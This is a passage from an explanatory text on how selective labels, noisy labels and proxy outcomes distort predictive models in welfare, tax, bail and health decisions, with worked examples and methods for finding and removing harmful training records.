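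Sparse data can also make a model's estimates more uncertain. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, studied models for choosing which US tax returns to audit and found large uncertainty estimates for people with high incomes. They suggest that the data may have included too few of these people's returns, that audits may miss what wealthy people conceal, or that the model may have lacked useful features. A method that favoured returns with uncertain estimates selected richer people for audit more often but did not recover more money.

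### Outcomes nobody has seen

The first results to arrive can be unrepresentative too. By December 2025, HMRC had closed 13,800 of its Child Benefit cases and found 8% of those claimants ineligible. By February, it had closed 23,300 and found 41% ineligible. Cases where the claimant was eligible had generally closed sooner. A model trained on the December results would have learned an ineligibility rate about one-fifth of the February figure.

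Outcomes often stay missing because officials choose which cases to examine. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose staff at the invented office investigated 1,000 of the 10,000 applications and found 250 errors, while another 50 errors went unseen among the other 9,000. The true error rate is 3%, but a model trained only on the investigated applications learns a rate of 25%. If the features did not help it tell applications apart, it would score every application 0.25 and predict 2,500 errors instead of 300. The model would still look well calibrated when tested on held-out cases from the same 1,000, because about 25% of those contain errors too.

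Labelling the unopened applications "no error" would bring the rate down to 2.5%, at the price of 50 wrong labels.

Better features solve the problem only if they include whatever staff used to choose cases. Suppose 100 applications have a late payslip. Staff investigate the 20 applicants who sounded evasive on the phone and find ten errors, while the other 80 applications contain four. No field records how anyone sounded, so a model trained on the investigated cases learns that a late payslip means a 50% chance of error, when the true figure is 14%. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes such a model as estimating the chance of error when an official already expects one, rather than the chance across all applications.

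In bail decisions the bias can go the other way, because outcomes are known only for defendants a judge thought safe enough to release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the ten with the highest risk according to the model. The researcher then compares missed court dates among the remaining 80 with those among the strict judge's 80. This avoids guessing what jailed defendants would have done, but it cannot show whether the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed could have been released safely.

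Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared a model with judges in New York City, where the chance timing of court shifts largely decides who hears a case. In their 2017 working paper of the same title, which used records of 758,027 defendants, they report that stricter judges had a jailing rate 13.0 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of the model's scores would have achieved the same reduction while raising the jailing rate by only 6.3 points.

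The 2018 article's main result is that a model could cut crime, which in the New York data means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. This is less certain because it involves releasing people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated those people's outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released, so the result could be wrong if judges had noticed something important that was not in the records. The conclusion stayed the same under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have seen. A model that imitated the judges' usual decisions also did better than the judges, which suggests that the unrecorded details mostly misled them. Benefits staff may be better or worse than judges at noticing important details that are not in the records.

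### What researchers have proposed since

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes training a model on officials' decisions for the kinds of case they always decide the same way, and on recorded outcomes for the rest. If staff never investigate pensioners, for example, the model would learn that pensioners make no errors. That is reasonable only if staff have good grounds for not investigating them.

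*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between officials to train a model as well as test it, but finds that the assumptions needed for an exact answer are too strong. Another option is to accept a range. In the invented office, the 9,000 unopened applications could contain between 0 and 9,000 errors, so the overall error rate lies between 2.5% and 92.5%. If the office assumes that unopened applications are no worse than opened ones, the upper limit falls to 25%.

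*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives limits of this kind for comparing models with human decisions when officials saw more than the records contain. Its method gives a single answer only if officials' choices were unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features, and every kind of case had some chance of selection. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) praises new work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that better justifies existing rules of thumb for such comparisons.

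A model used to choose which cases to accept or investigate also affects its future training data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, and everyone of that type has a positive outcome. Retraining on those outcomes gives the model no information about the applicants it rejected. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated insurers that always investigated the claims with the highest scores. This could prevent a model from ever learning the true pattern of fraud. When insurers instead chose claims at random, with higher-scoring claims more likely to be chosen, the model appeared to learn the pattern correctly.

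### Random audits as a source of labels

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns at random. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2019 figure of about 15,000 a year, though the number was falling. The IRS uses these audits to estimate unpaid tax and to train a model that helps choose other returns for audit. It does not train that model on audits it selected for risk. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) also trained its tax models on random audits only, using 71,900 of them and leaving out 791,900 selected ones.

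Henderson and colleagues simulated 600 audits a year over nine years of tax data to see what random audits cost. They counted an audit as finding nothing if it changed the tax bill by less than $200.

| How the audits were chosen | Tax recovered | Bias in estimated average underpayment | Audits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
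| 90% highest predicted, 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

Choosing a small share of tax returns at random cut the bias by more than half and cost little revenue. Always choosing the returns with the highest predictions recovered the most money, which may seem to conflict with the insurance simulations. Henderson and colleagues think the tax data varied enough for this method to keep selecting new kinds of return, but they warn that this might not happen with a larger population and budget.

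Random checks are less useful for learning about rare errors. Suppose the invented office checks 200 of its 9,000 unopened applications at random, so that each one stands for 45. It should expect to find about one error, which would give an estimate of 250 + 45 = 295 errors in total, close to the true 300. There is about a one-in-three chance that it finds none. Either way, the office would learn that the error rate among unopened applications is far below 25%, which would help it correct its scores. But a model can learn little from one example about what the other 49 unseen errors look like.

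The weight of 45 is correct only if the office knows each application's chance of selection, so record-keeping is important when selection becomes more complicated. The IRS has tested an AI method for selecting taxpayers for audit, but *Tax Gap* (2024), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the IRS had not documented key parts of the method.

Random selection also does not correct mistakes in the audits. If an examiner cannot trace a wealthy taxpayer's hidden income, the return enters the training data as correct.

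## Wrong labels and stand-in outcomes

Label noise means wrong labels, such as "correct" on a tax return that hides income. Random noise tends to make a model's scores less distinct, while systematic noise can make the model confidently wrong. Even accurate records can produce a misleading model if they capture only a stand-in for what an office wants to know.

### From the true rate to the recorded rate

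Suppose a share $p$ of similar applications contain a serious error. Reviewers miss a share $a$ of those errors and wrongly record an error in a share $b$ of the sound applications. The recorded errors are the real ones that reviewers caught plus the sound applications they misjudged:

$$P(\text{recorded positive}) = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

*Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) uses the same formula and lets $a$ and $b$ vary between kinds of case. A model with enough records learns the recorded rate, because predicting that rate minimizes log loss.

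If reviewers make mistakes at random, with $a$ and $b$ both 0.1 for every application, a true chance of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and a true chance of 0.1 becomes 0.18. The model is less confident than it should be, but it still ranks applications in the right order. The distortion matters more when the outcome being predicted is rare, since a true rate of 3% becomes 12.4%. Random mistakes can also cause overconfidence if a flexible model memorises the training labels, including the wrong ones.

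Systematic noise affects some kinds of cases more than others. Suppose 10% of foster carers' applications contain an error, but staff have misread the rules and treat fostering payments as undeclared income, so they also record an error in 90% of the carers' error-free applications. The recorded error rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.91, so the model gives carers a 0.91 chance of an error when the true chance is 0.10. Collecting more carers' applications would only make the model more confident, as long as the same staff label them.

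The pattern can be much harder to notice. Suppose half of the invented office's 10,000 applicants live alone and half share a home. In both groups, 3% of applications contain errors, and reviewers catch them all. But reviewers sometimes mistake a flatmate for an undeclared partner, so among applicants whose applications are sound, they wrongly accuse 10% of those who share a home, compared with 2% of those who live alone.

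| | Live alone | Share a home |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Real errors | 150 (3%) | 150 (3%) |
| Sound applications recorded as errors | 97 | 485 |
| All recorded errors | 247 (4.9%) | 635 (12.7%) |
| Share of recorded errors that are false | 39% | 76% |

The model learns to rate sharers as more than twice as likely to make an error. If the office checks the highest-scoring applications, it will check mostly sharers, and the same reviewers will keep recording errors that the applicants did not make.

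### Testing on the same faulty labels

The office's usual calibration test would not reveal the problem. The same reviewers labeled the held-out applications, so about 12.7% of the held-out sharers also have a recorded error. The scores match these records, so the expected calibration error is close to zero even though the scores for sharers are four times too high.

Recalibrating a model with unreliable labels can make its calibration worse. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) tested this on pictures sorted into animals and vehicles, each labelled by three people. Fitting a model's scores to the three people's labels improved calibration measured against those labels, but worsened it against more reliable reference labels. Correcting for the estimated rate of labelling mistakes improved calibration against the reference labels, but worsened it against the people's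 labels.

If an office knows how often its reviewers make mistakes, it can run the formula backwards. Write $q$ for the recorded rate:

$$p = \frac{q-b}{1-a-b}$$

For sharers this gives (0.127 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.03, the true rate. The office does not need to know which labels are wrong. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) relies on this to measure calibration with noisy labels. Noise changes the measured accuracy in each bin but not the model's confidence, and correcting the accuracy requires only the average noise in the bin.

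That method assumes the noise is uniform. The invented office's reviewers wrongly accuse 6% of sound applicants on average. If the office used 6% for everyone, it would estimate an error rate of 7.1% for sharers and minus 1.1% for people who live alone. Small mistakes in $b$ also distort the result. Assuming 8% instead of 10% for sharers raises their estimated error rate from 3% to 5.1%. The office can't work out $b$ from the training records alone, since a recorded rate of 12.7% could equally mean that 12.7% of sharers made errors and the reviewers were always right. To estimate $b$, the office would need to review a random sample again, more carefully.

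Hiding household type from the model would help only if no other field revealed it. A model that could not tell the groups apart would score everyone about 8.8%, which is still too high but no longer singles out sharers. In practice, rent or address may reveal who shares a home. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested wrong labels combined with such revealing features on five tabular and two medical imaging datasets. In some runs they removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume, while wrong labels combined with features that revealed the group could do far more damage. The wrong labels were artificial,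 so the experiments do not show how common such labels are in public records.

### Which people have the wrong label?

Among the invented applicants who live alone, 98% of the labels are right. But 97 of the 247 people with a recorded error did nothing wrong, and it is impossible to tell from the records which 97.

Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, call this a "lottery of mistakes". They give a prediction a regret of 1 if checking it against the recorded label gives a different result from checking it against the true label, and 0 otherwise. Regret therefore covers both undetected mistakes and correct predictions that look wrong. A case's expected regret is the chance that its recorded label is wrong.

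A small share of wrong labels can put many people at risk of having one. In one example, a disease affects 10% of patients and a test misses 10% of those who have it. Only 1% of the results are wrong, but 91% of patients test negative, and any of them might be ill.

To find predictions that depend on doubtful labels, Nagaraj and colleagues generate versions of what the true labels might have been:

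1. Assume values for $a$, $b$ and the true rate $p$.
2. Work out the chance that each recorded label is wrong. For a recorded error, it is $b(1-p)$ divided by the whole recorded rate.
3. Flip labels at random with those chances. Discard the draw if the share of flipped labels is far from what the assumed rates imply.
4. Train a model on the resulting labels.
5. Repeat many times, and count how often each case's prediction disagrees with its label in that draw.

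The share of disagreements is called ambiguity. In the example, 247 people live alone and have a recorded error. Each of their labels has a 39% chance of being wrong, so in 100 draws it becomes "no error" about 39 times. If every model predicts "no error" for one of these people, the prediction disagrees with her label in the other 61 or so draws, and her ambiguity is about 0.61. An applicant with no recorded error and the same prediction has an ambiguity of 0, because reviewers in this example never miss an error.

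The experiments used five clinical datasets with between 3,456 and 62,916 patients. The researchers treated the existing labels as true, changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative, and trained models on the result. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* gives these figures for logistic regression on the largest dataset, which concerns lung cancer:

| Positive labels changed | 5% | 20% | 40% |
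|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate according to the recorded labels | 32.2% | 32.7% | 30.0% |
| True error rate | 31.7% | 33.7% | 43.0% |
| Predictions with regret | 2.5% | 10.0% | 19.7% |
| Wrong predictions among those that looked right | 1.5% | 8.1% | 23.4% |

With the most noise, the model looked slightly better than before, even though its true error rate had risen by more than 11 percentage points. (The paper describes the last row as a share of all predictions, but its other figures add up only if that row is a share of the predictions that looked right.) Even with 5% of positive labels changed, 52.7% of patients had a label that might be wrong, because any negative label could be a changed positive.

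A training method that corrects for known noise rates helped a great deal on average. With 40% of positive labels changed, it lowered the true error rate on the lung cancer data to 31.1% and the share of wrong predictions among those that looked right to 11.3%. Regret stayed at 19.7% because it essentially counts wrong labels, which no training method changes. An office could therefore have a much better model and still be unable to tell a wrongly labelled person that the record was mistaken.

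Ambiguity can identify predictions that deserve less trust. On one dataset with 20% of positive labels changed, refusing to predict the 40% most ambiguous cases reduced errors on the rest by 6.6% compared with using the model's ordinary confidence to decide which cases to refuse. But the method needs the correct noise rates, which the researchers knew because they had added the noise themselves. A benefits office that wrongly assumed its reviewers treated people who share a home and people who live alone the same way would generate implausible estimates of the true labels for both groups.

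### Measuring something else

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome of interest. Even when it is recorded accurately, it can be a bad label. A study of homelessness prediction in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, included in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), took the use of homelessness services as its label, which misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. The researchers chose a 12-month period to include winter, when more homeless people there use shelters. They warn that the same label would miss more people in a warmer place.

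Arrest is a common proxy label for crime, but how misleading it is depends on the offence. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing has little effect on arrests.

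Fogliato and colleagues work out how far unrecorded offences could change a model's measured performance. The same reasoning applies to the invented office's 665 flags, 180 of which led to a recorded error. Suppose reviewers missed another 50 errors. If all 50 were among the flagged applications, precision would rise from 27% to 35% and recall from 60% to 66%. If all were among the unflagged ones, precision would stay at 27% and recall would fall to 51%. The office cannot tell from its records which case is closer to the truth.

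Fogliato and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a risk tool used in US criminal courts. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Some people explained the gap by the higher rearrest rate among Black defendants. The researchers asked what would follow if white defendants reoffended just as often but 12% of them had done so without being rearrested. Under most assumptions about who those people were, the gaps between the groups widened. The analysis tests how fragile the conclusion is, since nobody knows the true reoffending rates. For simplicity, it also assumes that there are no false arrests and that every offence by a Black defendant is on record.

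### Health costs and health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of a proxy label, examined a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the label was how much their care cost in the following year. Cost was a plausible label because sicker people generally cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and the care programme was partly meant to save money.

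The researchers had the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The model's cost predictions were calibrated for both groups. Among patients with the median score, average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients were in worse health than white patients with the same score, including having more severe diabetes.

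The two results are consistent because the hospital and other providers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as difficulty getting to appointments and lower trust in doctors. Leaving race out of the model's features did not prevent the problem, because a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate the needs of anyone who gets less care than they need.

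In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the selection cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until those near the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new models on the same features but with different labels, and compared each model's highest-scoring 3% of patients.

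| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, and none did badly on the others. Someone comparing only their overall performance could have chosen any of them. Yet choosing one model over another could nearly double the share of Black patients in the top group.

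Doctors made the final decision for many patients but did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score band, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

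The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients have less access to care, the true gap may have been wider than the recorded gap.

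### Rotterdam's "fraud" label

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with help from the consulting firm Accenture to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, 2023) is based on the model, its code and data about 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 features, including age, language skills and caseworkers' opinions of a person's appearance.

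The training data labeled each person "yes fraud" or "no fraud". But "yes fraud" covered unintended breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones, according to the methodology that the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published with the story. Someone who had misunderstood a form got the same label as someone who had hidden a job. If nine in ten breaches were honest mistakes, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.40 would mean a 40% chance of a breach but only about a 4% chance of deliberate fraud.

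The label may also partly explain why the model was more likely to flag people who struggled with Dutch. When the journalists changed everyone's language fields from good Dutch to poor Dutch, the model became 2.2 times as likely to flag people. People who read Dutch badly may well make more mistakes on Dutch forms, and those mistakes are labelled as fraud. The city did not give the journalists the labels, so they could not check this explanation or test whether the model's flags were right more often for some groups than for others.

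About half of the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with about 21% in a random sample, so the scores were probably too high overall. This alone would not have changed whom the city investigated, because it ranked people by score and chose those at the top. But mistakes that affected some groups more than others could change the ranking. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880. Yet age was the most important feature, and being young raised a person's score.

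Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If that means its flags were right 1.5 times as often, about 32% of the people it flagged would have broken a rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the results for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but the improvement was small for such an intrusive system and far below the 2.9-fold improvement DWP reported for its Advances model.

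The city told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted to find changes in people's circumstances quickly, before they built up large debts from overpayments. A label that includes honest mistakes is reasonable for that purpose if a high score leads only to a phone call or a request for a bank statement. Some people the model flagged had only their documents checked, but investigators went into other people's homes, looked through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

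To separate fraud from mistakes, investigators would have to record whether a breach was deliberate, and they may disagree about that. Amsterdam's later model avoided the word "fraud" and predicted which applications were worth investigating, but it also learned from past investigations. The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that the model's labels were open to subjective interpretation.

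## Finding and removing harmful training data

The invented office cannot recheck 10,000 labels by hand. A program can pick out the records whose labels look wrong, or those that do the model most harm, so that staff can look at these first. The office can then correct the records or filter them, which means removing them before it trains the model. (Deleting a whole field, such as one that gives away the outcome, is a separate repair.)

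### Confident learning

If a model is sure that an application is sound but the records say it contained an error, one of the two is wrong. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out in *Confident Learning* (2019), uses such disagreements to estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones:

1. Split the records into, say, four parts. Train a model on three parts and score the fourth, then rotate until every record has a score. These scores are "out-of-sample", because a model that had trained on a record might simply have memorised its label.
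2. Set a threshold for each label. This is the average probability the model gives to that label among the records that carry it.
3. Count a record as probably belonging to a class if the model's probability for that class reaches the threshold. If a record qualifies for several classes, choose the most probable one.
4. Tabulate the given labels against the likely ones.
5. Remove or recheck the records where the two disagree, and train the final model on the rest.

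The threshold for label $j$ is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p(j \mid x)$$

where $X_j$ is the set of records labelled $j$ and $\hat p(j \mid x)$ is the out-of-sample probability.

Suppose the office's records label 300 applications "error" and 9,700 "no error". The applications labelled "error" have an average score of 0.60, which becomes the threshold for "error". Those labelled "no error" have an average score of 0.05, so the threshold for "no error" is 0.95. An application labelled "error" with a score of 0.03 has a 0.97 probability of "no error", which is above that threshold, so it counts as probably mislabelled. One with a score of 0.30 reaches neither threshold, so it is not counted.

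| Label in the records | Probably an error | Probably no error | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error (300) | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| No error (9,700) | 40 | 7,960 | 1,700 |

A quarter of the counted "error" labels look wrong, which suggests that 75 of all 300 are wrong and 225 are right. By the same reasoning, about 49 of the 9,700 "no error" labels hide a real error, so the estimated number of real errors is 225 + 49 = 274. After the removals, the method gives each remaining "error" record a weight of 274/225, or about 1.22, to make up for the real errors that were labeled "no error".

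Using a separate threshold for each label helps when one label is rare. A model trained on few examples of that label may give even correctly labelled ones modest scores, and a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would flag many of them as mislabelled.

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, after switching 20% of the training labels. Training on the cleaned data raised accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1%. The method found 86% of the wrong labels, but a third of the labels it flagged were correct. People also checked 500 images the method flagged in ImageNet, a much larger set whose labels had not been switched. They found a problem with 58%, though some of these were overlapping categories, such as "missile" and "projectile", rather than mistakes. An office that deletes everything a detector flags should therefore expect to lose many good records.

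The method also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer. The invented office's reviewers break this assumption because they wrongly accuse people who share a home more often than people who live alone. In the extreme case where household type is the only feature, the model gives sharers a 0.127 probability of error and people who live alone 0.049, and the thresholds are 0.105 for "error" and 0.913 for "no error". The method then treats every person living alone who has a recorded error, and every sharer who doesn't, as mislabelled. If the office removed all these records, it would keep 4,753 people who live alone, none with an error, and 635 sharers, all with one. The retrained model would be almost certain that every sharer had made an error, although the true rate is 3%. More features would usually soften this effect, but the method cannot detect that its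 assumption is false.

### Calibrating the detector

Detectors of this kind rely on a model's confidence, so the model's miscalibration carries over to them. Models tend to be underconfident about rare classes, which can lead a detector to flag correct labels as wrong. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with text messages, about 90% of them legitimate. The five messages that an uncalibrated detector rated most likely to be mislabelled were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. A benefits office with the same problem would discard many of its 300 recorded errors, which are the most useful records for training its model.

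The main experiment used 19 tabular and text datasets whose labels came from simple automatic rules, such as treating any film review that contains "pleasant" as positive. For each of four detectors, the researchers removed the least trusted records, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured its log loss on correctly labelled test cases. Calibrating the detector with isotonic regression improved the result in 54 of the 76 comparisons and worsened it in 11. Platt scaling improved 56 and worsened 8. These are some of the losses for CleanLab, a detector based on confident learning, with isotonic regression:

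| Dataset | No filtering | Uncalibrated detector | Calibrated detector | Only the wrong labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Spam emails | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Bank marketing | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Census | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Basketball | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Calibration made filtering as good as a perfect clean-up on the Yelp reviews, but on the basketball data it made filtering worse than leaving the wrong labels in. The experiment measured how useful the filtered data were for training, so it does not directly show what share of the flags were correct.

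The gains also depended on having some correct labels. When Chibane and colleagues calibrated the detector with cases mislabelled in the same way as the training data, calibration was about as likely to worsen the results as to improve them. A few dozen correctly labelled cases were enough to help, and using more than a few hundred added little. An office's best reviewers could probably recheck that many.

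Hao and colleagues add a second model and flag a label only if both calibrated models reject it with high confidence. Raising the confidence threshold makes the flags more reliable but leaves more wrong labels undetected. As with any ensemble, adding a model helps little if both were trained on the same wrong labels.

### Influence functions

A record can harm a model even if its label is correct, and a wrong label may do hardly any harm. The direct way to measure a record's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and see how the predictions change. For the invented office, that would mean training 10,000 models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics:

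$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training record and $z_{\text{test}}$ is a new case. The gradient $\nabla L$ describes how the loss on a case changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the current parameters. The sharper the curve, the less a single record can shift them. The formula combines how strongly the record pushes the parameters, how far they can move, and whether the movement raises or lowers the loss on the new case. Removing one of $n$ records changes that loss by about $-I/n$, so a record with a positive $I$ is harmful.

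Suppose a simple model gives all foster carers the same score, and two of the 20 in its training data are labelled "error", so the score is 0.10. For this model, the gradient is the score minus the label, which is 0.10 for a new, sound application and −0.90 for a record labelled "error". $H$ is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The influence of the "error" record is then −0.10 × (1/0.09) × (−0.90) = 1.0, so removing it should lower the loss on the new application by 1.0/20 = 0.050. Retraining without the record gives a score of 1/19 and lowers the loss by 0.051.

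Two records can have the same influence even if one is labeled wrongly and the other correctly. The formula finds records that hurt performance on the chosen cases, but someone still has to check whether those records are mistaken. Koh and Liang tested it as a way to choose which records to recheck. They switched 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, then simulated a person checking emails and correcting the wrong labels. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with those that had the highest training loss or choosing at random.

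Influence matches retraining more closely for some models than for others. Koh and Liang found a close match for logistic regression on pictures of handwritten digits, and a correlation of 0.86 for a small neural network that had not finished training. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that influence is often a poor match for retraining in neural networks, though it should work well for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) gives two reasons: a network may have no single best set of parameters, and developers usually stop training early. For such a network, the formula instead estimates how the existing model would change if a developer adjusted it slightly to fit one record better or worse while keeping its parameters and predictions close to what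 they were. The formula also needs a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, so it does not directly apply to boosted trees.

An office can also measure influence on confidence to find which old cases made a model so confident about a claimant. The sign of the score may then have a different meaning. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the record would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

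### Removing what harms the worst-served group

Influence on one new case is a narrow guide to what to delete. Researchers at MIT extended the idea to whole groups in 2024. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, look for the training records that contribute most to a model's failures on the groups it serves worst:

1. Train a model and measure its loss for each group in a set of held-out cases. Only these cases need group labels.
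2. Estimate how much each training record raises or lowers the model's support for the right answer on each held-out case. The researchers used TRAK, a method based on gradients, and averaged its estimates over 100 trained models.
3. Average the effects within each group.
4. Combine the group averages, with more weight on groups that have a high loss.
5. Remove every record whose combined effect is negative, and retrain.

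The combined effect of record $i$ is

$$A_i = \sum_g w_g\,\tau_i(g), \qquad w_g = \frac{e^{\ell_g}}{\sum_{g'} e^{\ell_{g'}}}$$

where $\tau_i(g)$ is the record's average effect on group $g$ and $\ell_g$ is the model's loss for that group. Suppose the loss is 0.2 for most applicants and 1.2 for foster carers. The weights are then 0.27 and 0.73. A record with an effect of +0.02 on most applicants and −0.01 on carers has a combined effect of −0.002, so the method removes it, even though it helps the larger group twice as much as it harms the carers.

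The researchers tested the method on three picture tasks and one text task. In each, a misleading pattern linked the answer to something irrelevant. In the age task, for example, most "old" faces were men and most "young" faces were women. The table gives the accuracy for the group that the model got wrong most often. "Balancing" means deleting records at random until all groups are the same size, and "reweighting" means sampling each group equally often during training.

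| Task | Ordinary training | Balancing | Reweighting | Targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old or young face | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Blond hair or not | 45.9% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Land bird or water bird | 57.9% | 85.5% | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| How two sentences relate | 67.2% | 67.8% | 68.4% | 76.0% |

Targeted removal matched or beat both alternatives, which need a group label for every training record. Some more complicated methods did slightly better on individual tasks.

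The age data contained 40,000 pictures from the larger groups and 10,000 from the smaller ones, so balancing deleted 30,000. Targeted removal needed to delete only about 10,000. The paper's introduction gives the figure as "2.4×" fewer rather than three times fewer, perhaps because the standard rule in step 5 removes slightly more than the best number. Many of the removed pictures were mislabelled, such as platinum-blond people recorded as having gray hair. Deleting whole categories instead worked poorly. Removing the five worst, including all "young" people with "gray hair", brought accuracy for the worst-served group to only 68.4%.

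A variant of the method, which looks for neglected groups without group labels, reached 76.0% on the age task. But Zewe, in the MIT article *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy*, notes that using it to find unknown groups would take some intuition about which groups to look for. Jain and colleagues did not test either version on anything like benefit records. They also measured accuracy rather than calibration, so after the removals a model could be more accurate for the worst-off group and still be overconfident about it.

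### Remove, relabel, reweight or collect more

If staff can find out the right label, correcting it is usually better than deleting the record. In the earlier example, two of the 20 foster carers made an error. Suppose staff also wrongly recorded an error for 16 of the other 18, and a perfect detector finds those 16 wrong labels. If the office deletes the 16 records, four carers remain, two of whom made an error, so the model learns an error rate of 50%. If it corrects the labels, the model learns the true rate of 10%. Confident learning's weights would not solve this, because they apply to everyone with the same label and 20 carers would hardly affect them.

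Correcting records takes staff time and evidence that may no longer exist. If a model chooses the new labels, its mistakes enter the records as facts. Removal suits records that nobody can repair, such as a file that mixes up two claimants, as long as these records are few and do not come mostly from one group.

Reweighting is appropriate when the labels are right but some kinds of case make up too small a share of the data. It keeps every record, but it also increases the effect of any wrong labels in the records given more weight. If each randomly checked application stands for 45, one wrong label from a careless review counts as 45 errors. A group with very few records, such as the foster carers, needs more data, preferably from a random sample of that group.

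### What a clean-up can cost

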